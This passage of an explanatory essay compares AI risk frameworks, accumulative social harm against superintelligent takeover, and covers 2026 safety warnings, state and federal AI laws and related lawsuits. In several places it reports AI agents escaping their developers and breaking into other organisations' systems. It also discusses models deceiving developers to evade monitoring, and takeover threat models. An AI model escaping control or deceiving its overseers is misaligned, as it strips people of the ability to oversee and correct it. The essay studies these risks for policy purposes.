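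In the scenario, the chain of events begins with manipulation. Assistants and recommendation systems learn how each person responds and repeatedly appeal to the same prejudices, while fabricated videos fill the news. Each success makes the next attempt easier. AI's success at raising donations is good evidence that it can persuade people, but it doesn't show that constant hidden pressure would work on a whole society.

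People then stop trusting what they see and the institutions that govern them. Kasirzadeh adds surveillance as a cause, citing a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece, the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland, and interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe in which people described censoring themselves because they might be under surveillance. These cases show that surveillance can damage political life, but not that AI-made falsehoods have destroyed a country's trust in its institutions.

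Meanwhile, the scenario's economy becomes fragile. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. These figures are assumptions, far beyond anything economists have measured.

The shock is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Evidence that AI can carry out cyberattacks is growing. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into other companies, and Mowshowitz reports that a model called GLM 5.3 was able to compromise the Firefox browser. Blacking out three continents at once would be far harder than either.

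The spread of the blackouts to markets, hospitals and communications is the best-supported link. Kasirzadeh cites the large blackouts of 2003 in North America and Europe, and research showing how one failed part of a network can overload the next. Trading programs can magnify a small error in a similar way.

Next, the earlier loss of trust prevents a joint response. People who no longer believe official announcements riot instead of following them, and governments busy with their own crises don't help each other. Kasirzadeh cites Covid-19 to show how quickly a local problem can become global. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, so it is also evidence that societies can take a very large shock without collapsing.

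In the final step, regional conflicts grow into wider wars and civilisation can't recover. There is almost no evidence for this step. Past civilisations have collapsed, but people survived and built new ones. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is so interconnected that a collapse could spread everywhere at once. That is a reason to expect a worse disaster than in the past, but not a permanent one. She allows a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophe rather than existential catastrophe, which is much easier to defend.

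### Whether a long chain is any less speculative

Critics who call the takeover story far-fetched have reason to question this one too. If it requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. Kasirzadeh could reply that the events are not independent, because she argues that each failure makes the next more likely. If the first event has a 50% chance and each of the other four then has an 80% chance, the probability rises to about 20%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so choosing between 3% and 20% is as much a judgement as Alexander's estimate of one in five.

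Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as an advantage, because governments can use it to work out what to monitor. She wants computer simulations of how the harms interact, and early warnings when society approaches a dangerous threshold. She leaves finding those thresholds to later research. Until researchers find them, an official who sees public trust falling cannot know whether the fall is dangerous.

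Her account does have a practical advantage over the takeover story, because researchers can study many of the links separately and act on them now. Reducing fraud or securing a power station is useful even if the rest of the chain never happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor find two differences between their view and hers. Her scenario relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they worry more about companies and governments pursuing their ordinary interests. They also think such harms are serious but unlikely to be existential. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that they should have been clearer that resilience matters for these diffuse harms too.

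### What each plan would pay for

A plan focused on AI takeover would direct money and political effort mainly at the most advanced models. Kasirzadeh compares the controls such a plan needs to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. She would keep those controls and add a network of monitors for the rest of society, much as financial regulators watch for risks that no single bank would notice.

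| | Normal technology | Accumulative risk | Takeover-focused plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | How people misuse AI and which defences work | How social harms combine | How to align and control very capable systems |
| Regulation | Mainly uses of AI, with transparency rules for developers | Linked monitors in each sector, with central oversight of advanced AI | Who may build and release advanced AI |
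| Main warning sign | Attackers gaining on defenders | Several institutions weakening together | A model that deceives or escapes its developers |

The first and last plans conflict most sharply over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders everywhere to have good AI, while someone who expects a takeover wants as few groups as possible to have a system that might escape.

Their objection to sweeping restrictions does not extend to laws about existing harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, as a Jotwell review of their essay points out. They do criticise rules that label a whole field, such as insurance or hiring, "high-risk", because tasks within one field can differ so much in risk. A system that decides who receives benefits can ruin a family, while one that only converts scanned forms into text is fairly harmless.

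Defending the power grid fits all three plans. A government could pay experts to attack the grid's control systems with the best available AI, reward outsiders who report flaws, and make sure that operators repair them. For Narayanan and Kapoor, this would protect a vulnerable public service against criminals and also limit what a misaligned AI could do. For Kasirzadeh, it would make the shock in her scenario less likely. For someone who fears a takeover, it would make it harder for an escaped system to gain power over people by controlling the grid, though a superintelligence might find another way. They would disagree about how much safer this makes people, but the work can start before they settle their disagreement about superintelligence.

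Governments have done surprisingly little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because resilience needs new laws, steady funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the American federal government is not good at any of these. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more quickly, and many people find it satisfying to make those companies bear the burden.

### If resilience comes too late

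The most serious problem for resilience is speed. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It still concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, precisely because AI is not normal and defenders must not fall behind.

This worry is greater if the theory of slow adoption is right. Hospitals and power companies take years to adopt new tools, including new defences. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability becomes freely available four months after a laboratory first develops it, and hospitals need three years to protect themselves. If hospitals start as soon as the laboratory develops the ability, they are exposed for 32 months. A rule that delayed the ability's spread by another four months would still leave them exposed for 28 months.

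Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restrictions alone won't protect hospitals, but resilience won't either unless work on it begins well before the danger appears. AI can speed up part of that work. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Hospitals still need money and staff to install the safer software.

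Some attacks also leave no time to adapt. A community can learn from a blackout after restoring electricity, but not from a pathogen that kills nearly everyone. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan propose blocking the steps between a model's advice and a working weapon, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures are sensible whatever one thinks of AI. But resilience would only delay a superintelligence that could find a way around every barrier, so people who expect such a system soon have good reason to want limits on building it as well.

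### Joining safety and ethics research

If social harms can grow into catastrophes, it makes little sense for separate groups of researchers to study each. Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms combine as to the failure of a superintelligence. She also thinks methods can move between the fields. For example, researchers first wanted interpretable models partly to expose unfair decisions, and safety researchers now examine networks for signs of deception.

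Roytburg and Miller find other common ground between ethics and safety researchers. Ethics researchers want somebody to be accountable when a system causes harm, while safety researchers want people to be able to supervise systems too complex to check directly. Both goals require a person with enough information and authority to step in. Roytburg and Miller call for joint research programmes and places to publish the results.

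They also describe a complaint from the safety side that mirrors the distraction argument. Engineers say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for them to know what to change in a model. This is sometimes true, but a joint project could make the request precise. For example, engineers building a filter for toxic language could work from the start with people who study African American English, and agree on a limit for how often the filter wrongly blocks speakers of that dialect.

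The existing links between the fields are fragile because they depend on a few authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 300 best-connected authors from their network of 4,564, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.5%. A funder who wants the fields to work together should probably fund more people trained in both, because another conference would mostly bring together the few who already talk to each other.

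Narayanan and Kapoor expect the two camps to keep their different worldviews, and suggest adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design a study together. One such study could follow a group of hospitals for two years while hired attackers use the newest AI models against them. Both sides would state beforehand whether they expect the hospitals' defences to keep up. Joint work will not settle how to divide a budget between reducing bias and preventing extinction.

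## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and AI law

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. It also brought the argument about extinction into legislatures, which had already passed several laws on catastrophic AI risk.

### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but kept going because they expected any rival who reached superintelligence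 first to be less responsible.

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought the safety work was too weak for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that a company in a race would eventually skip steps.

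Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. His personal estimate, not a company forecast, was a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as Gaydio reports. The two judgements are compatible because he was worried about AI that builds a smarter version of itself, which he thought was arriving faster than expected.

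### Whose lives the warnings were about

Coxon wrote almost entirely about people alive now. He wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and asked other researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like. He came closest to the long-term framing when he complained that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but concern for civilisation need not extend to the distant future. In the widely quoted passages, neither he nor Hubinger mentioned future generations.

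People can object to the risk Hubinger described without a theory about posterity, because it threatens those alive today. His 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year. Roughly 0.9% of Americans die each year from all causes, so if he is right, the average American's risk of dying is more than twice what the mortality tables show. Axios compared his statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

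### Why this warning spread

Others had given similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had come second to products. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, and his post drew about a million views in two days.

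One difference was that colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Another difference was that Americans had already turned against the industry. Most came to oppose new data centres in February and March 2026, and in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In the first quarter of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth roughly $130 billion.

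If anger about electricity bills made people more willing to listen to Coxon, then concern about a present harm led them to pay attention to extinction. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the distraction argument.

The size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right, because repetition can spread true and false warnings equally easily. Lichtenberg cites what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it.

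Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was preparing a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones called for a new international treaty in a letter to Andy Burnham that cited Hubinger's comments.

### Whether the industry imposed the story

In an October essay for Prospect, Philip Ball objects that hardly anyone asked where these claims came from. He argues that reporters assumed the people who build the technology must know best, and he blames the industry for encouraging this. He says technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and have presented technical progress as if it were a law of nature. He argues that a warning of extinction fits this myth because it implies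 that only genius could have made something so dangerous, and he calls the result "narrative capture".

Others suspected a commercial motive. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a machine powerful enough to destroy us also seems to deserve a huge share of society's resources. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Anthropic was then weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

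The marketing theory fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept shares in OpenAI, but his post accused OpenAI too. Hubinger's timing looks more suspicious, although a company that wanted to impress investors could have boasted about its models' abilities without adding that it has no plan for controlling their successors.

Ball's history is also incomplete. His own essay mentions Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic. The companies got the story from philosophers and computer scientists, and some of their founders started companies because they believed it. Money and publicity have since made it much more prominent.

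His argument about expertise is stronger. When Marks writes that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", he is describing his own work, and outsiders should take that seriously. But the probability of extinction also depends on how governments would respond, how quickly an AI could build what it needed, and what other AI systems would do. Training language models doesn't give anyone special knowledge of these things. An interviewer could have asked Hubinger which parts of his estimate rested on experiments and which on guesses about the world outside the laboratory.

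Not all critics on the left agreed with Ball. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) drew two lessons from that summer's reports: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives the critics' case that this is happening in AI, with the leading companies exaggerating the danger to invite regulation that only they can afford. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term "regulatory capture" for the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November.

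Safety rules can favor large companies over smaller ones. Suppose a rule required tests and audits that cost every developer $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might therefore welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer.

The companies' behaviour gives this theory mixed support. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's first bill on catastrophic AI risk, and Anthropic offered only lukewarm support after amendments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that in 2025 Silicon Valley executives and investors put more than $100 million into a pro-AI super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited money on elections. People who expected to profit from strict rules would be unlikely to spend so much to elect opponents of those rules. But the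 industry is divided, and Anthropic could gain from a law that its competitors dislike.

Regulatory capture is a greater danger when officials must approve each model, because they will depend on a few companies for technical knowledge and perhaps for their next jobs. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's plan for AI, took a full-time post at Anthropic. He then said he would step down as chair of a state research agency, after MPs complained of a possible conflict of interest (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*).

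If competitors agreed to slow down, each could also avoid the expense of racing the others. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

A rule can prevent a disaster and favour large companies at the same time, so legislators learn little by guessing whether an executive is sincere. They would do better to ask who must comply, what compliance costs, and who checks it.

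### What the companies have given up

Companies can drop voluntary safety promises whenever they want. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing after their models broke into other organisations' computers that summer, but OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic had abandoned one of its unilateral safety commitments in February, and the Financial Times reported that it had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release.

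Amodei went further in his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would use the time to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of a model's development. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and as an experiment it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

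These are real costs for a company that had just sold shares to the public, but the training delay gains very little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and so does everyone else's work. The estimate depends on the forecasters' model, but one company is unlikely to slow the whole field much by itself. That supports Amodei's case for rules that bind every developer, and it means Anthropic's restraint is not a substitute for them.

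People alive today might ask for the wait of two or three months that Amodei proposes, but a strong longtermist should want a far longer one. In the earlier example, the best delay was eight months for people who counted only their own life expectancy and 29 years for someone who counted the whole future. Developers would repeat Amodei's wait for each much stronger model, so the total could grow.

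### What the state laws cover

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

| Law | Harm it addresses | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes | Write a safety protocol; be able to shut the model down; pay for yearly audits; don't release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
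| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, after amendments | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar catastrophic harms | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

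The two Californian texts define catastrophe by deaths and damage that a court could count, and do not mention unborn generations. SB 53's threshold of fifty people is one in 160 million of those alive today. An attack that killed sixty people and one that killed everyone would both exceed it. That makes sense for a law meant to prevent disasters, though a strong longtermist thinks the second attack is incomparably worse.

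The influence of AI safety research is clearer in SB 53's list of dangers, which includes models that evade their developer's control as well as models that help with biological or nuclear weapons. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This rule in effect covers Alexander's sleeper agents. Large developers must also assess the risk from models they use only internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents escaped before any customer had used them.

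The Center for AI Safety, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored SB 1047 through its political arm. People who feared extinction helped write the bill, but they focused it on mass deaths and attacks on infrastructure, which voters and judges already recognise as harms.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Critics from AI ethics make a similar point when they ask regulators to look at how a system affects people rather than how powerful it is. Newsom did not object that the bill gave too much weight to the far future.

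SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 mainly in enforcement. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow a plan that it writes itself. The Illinois audits partly make up for this because an outsider will check whether the company followed its plan, but an auditor can do little if the plan itself is weak.

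The penalties shrank as well. A first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a company up to 10% of the price of the computing power used in training, or $100 million for a billion-dollar run. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest subject to the full set of duties, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company worth $2 trillion, it is negligible.

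### The bills in Congress

No federal law of this kind exists yet. On 4 December the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

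Most of that draft would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling at the rate METR reported, it will double five times in that period, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. The regulator would start out regulating models very different from those Congress had in mind.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

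The long-term framing helps the case for a long halt more than it helps the other proposals, because it makes the medical advances lost during the wait matter much less. But people can also support the ban because they expect superintelligence to kill them, or because they want to keep their jobs. Sanders has campaigned against AI on behalf of workers for some time, and his fear of superintelligence also predates Coxon's post. On a May episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Nathalie Maréchal said she had been following his "descent into doomerism for a while now".

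### The companies' warnings in court

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. As Claims Journal reported, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

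The main such law lets a court stop a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. One test of unfairness weighs the harm a practice does to its victims against its usefulness. Those victims are people the practice affects, so the plaintiffs don't need to rely on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. They do need to show a believable danger, and the defendants have described one themselves. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

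If the companies stand by the warnings, they must explain why it is fair to impose such a risk on the public. Disowning them would raise the question of why they said such things to customers and investors. They could reply that Hubinger spoke only for himself, though that is harder to say of a chief executive. They could also argue that stopping would leave AI development to less careful rivals, so an order against five American companies would increase the danger.

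The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, and the risk of a future extinction has not yet caused such a loss. California's supreme court eased this requirement in 2023 by letting an organisation count staff time it had diverted to deal with a harmful practice. Even so, a judge may well hesitate to halt an industry under a statute usually applied to misleading prices, particularly while Congress is considering bills on the subject.

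Whatever the court decides, the suit may discourage executives from giving warnings that could be quoted in a complaint, and the public would then know less about what they fear. A law requiring disclosure could prevent this by making silence a violation. The rules for selling shares already do so to some extent. Nolan points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI have to describe the risks of their business to investors before they go public, perhaps including existential risks.

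### "Effective altruism" as an accusation

Some politicians use "effective altruism", the name of the movement behind much long-term AI safety work, as an insult. On 27 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on X that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. He accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to force the military into submission.

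Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Neither restriction depends on concern for the far future, and civil liberties groups with no interest in longtermism have opposed both uses for years. Hegseth's phrase let him attack the company's supposed ideology instead of defending those uses.

Gebru and Torres use the same association from the opposite political direction, but they support it with a detailed argument about the movement's history. Long-term language may therefore be a liability for a company even when its position has nothing to do with the long term. That is another reason to expect official documents to refer to deaths and damage.

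### What was already under way

All three state laws were in place before Coxon resigned. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The federal government had also taken its most forceful step by then, using its national security powers in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. It did not appeal to future generations. In July, after the models' escapes, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the federal government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

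Politicians began treating the subject more urgently in September. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, and the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed a slowdown. Six companies signed an accord with the White House by mid-October, and the midterm elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Coxon was only partly responsible for these changes, since the summer's hacking incidents and the anger over data centres also contributed.

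The long-term framing had its effect much earlier, when it persuaded donors to pay for research on deception and loss of control that few others would fund. It also helped create the organisations that later sponsored bills. Without those organisations, California might still have passed a law on AI-assisted weapons, because governments have long worried about weapons. It seems much less likely that a legislature in 2025 would have required companies to report a model for deceiving its developers.
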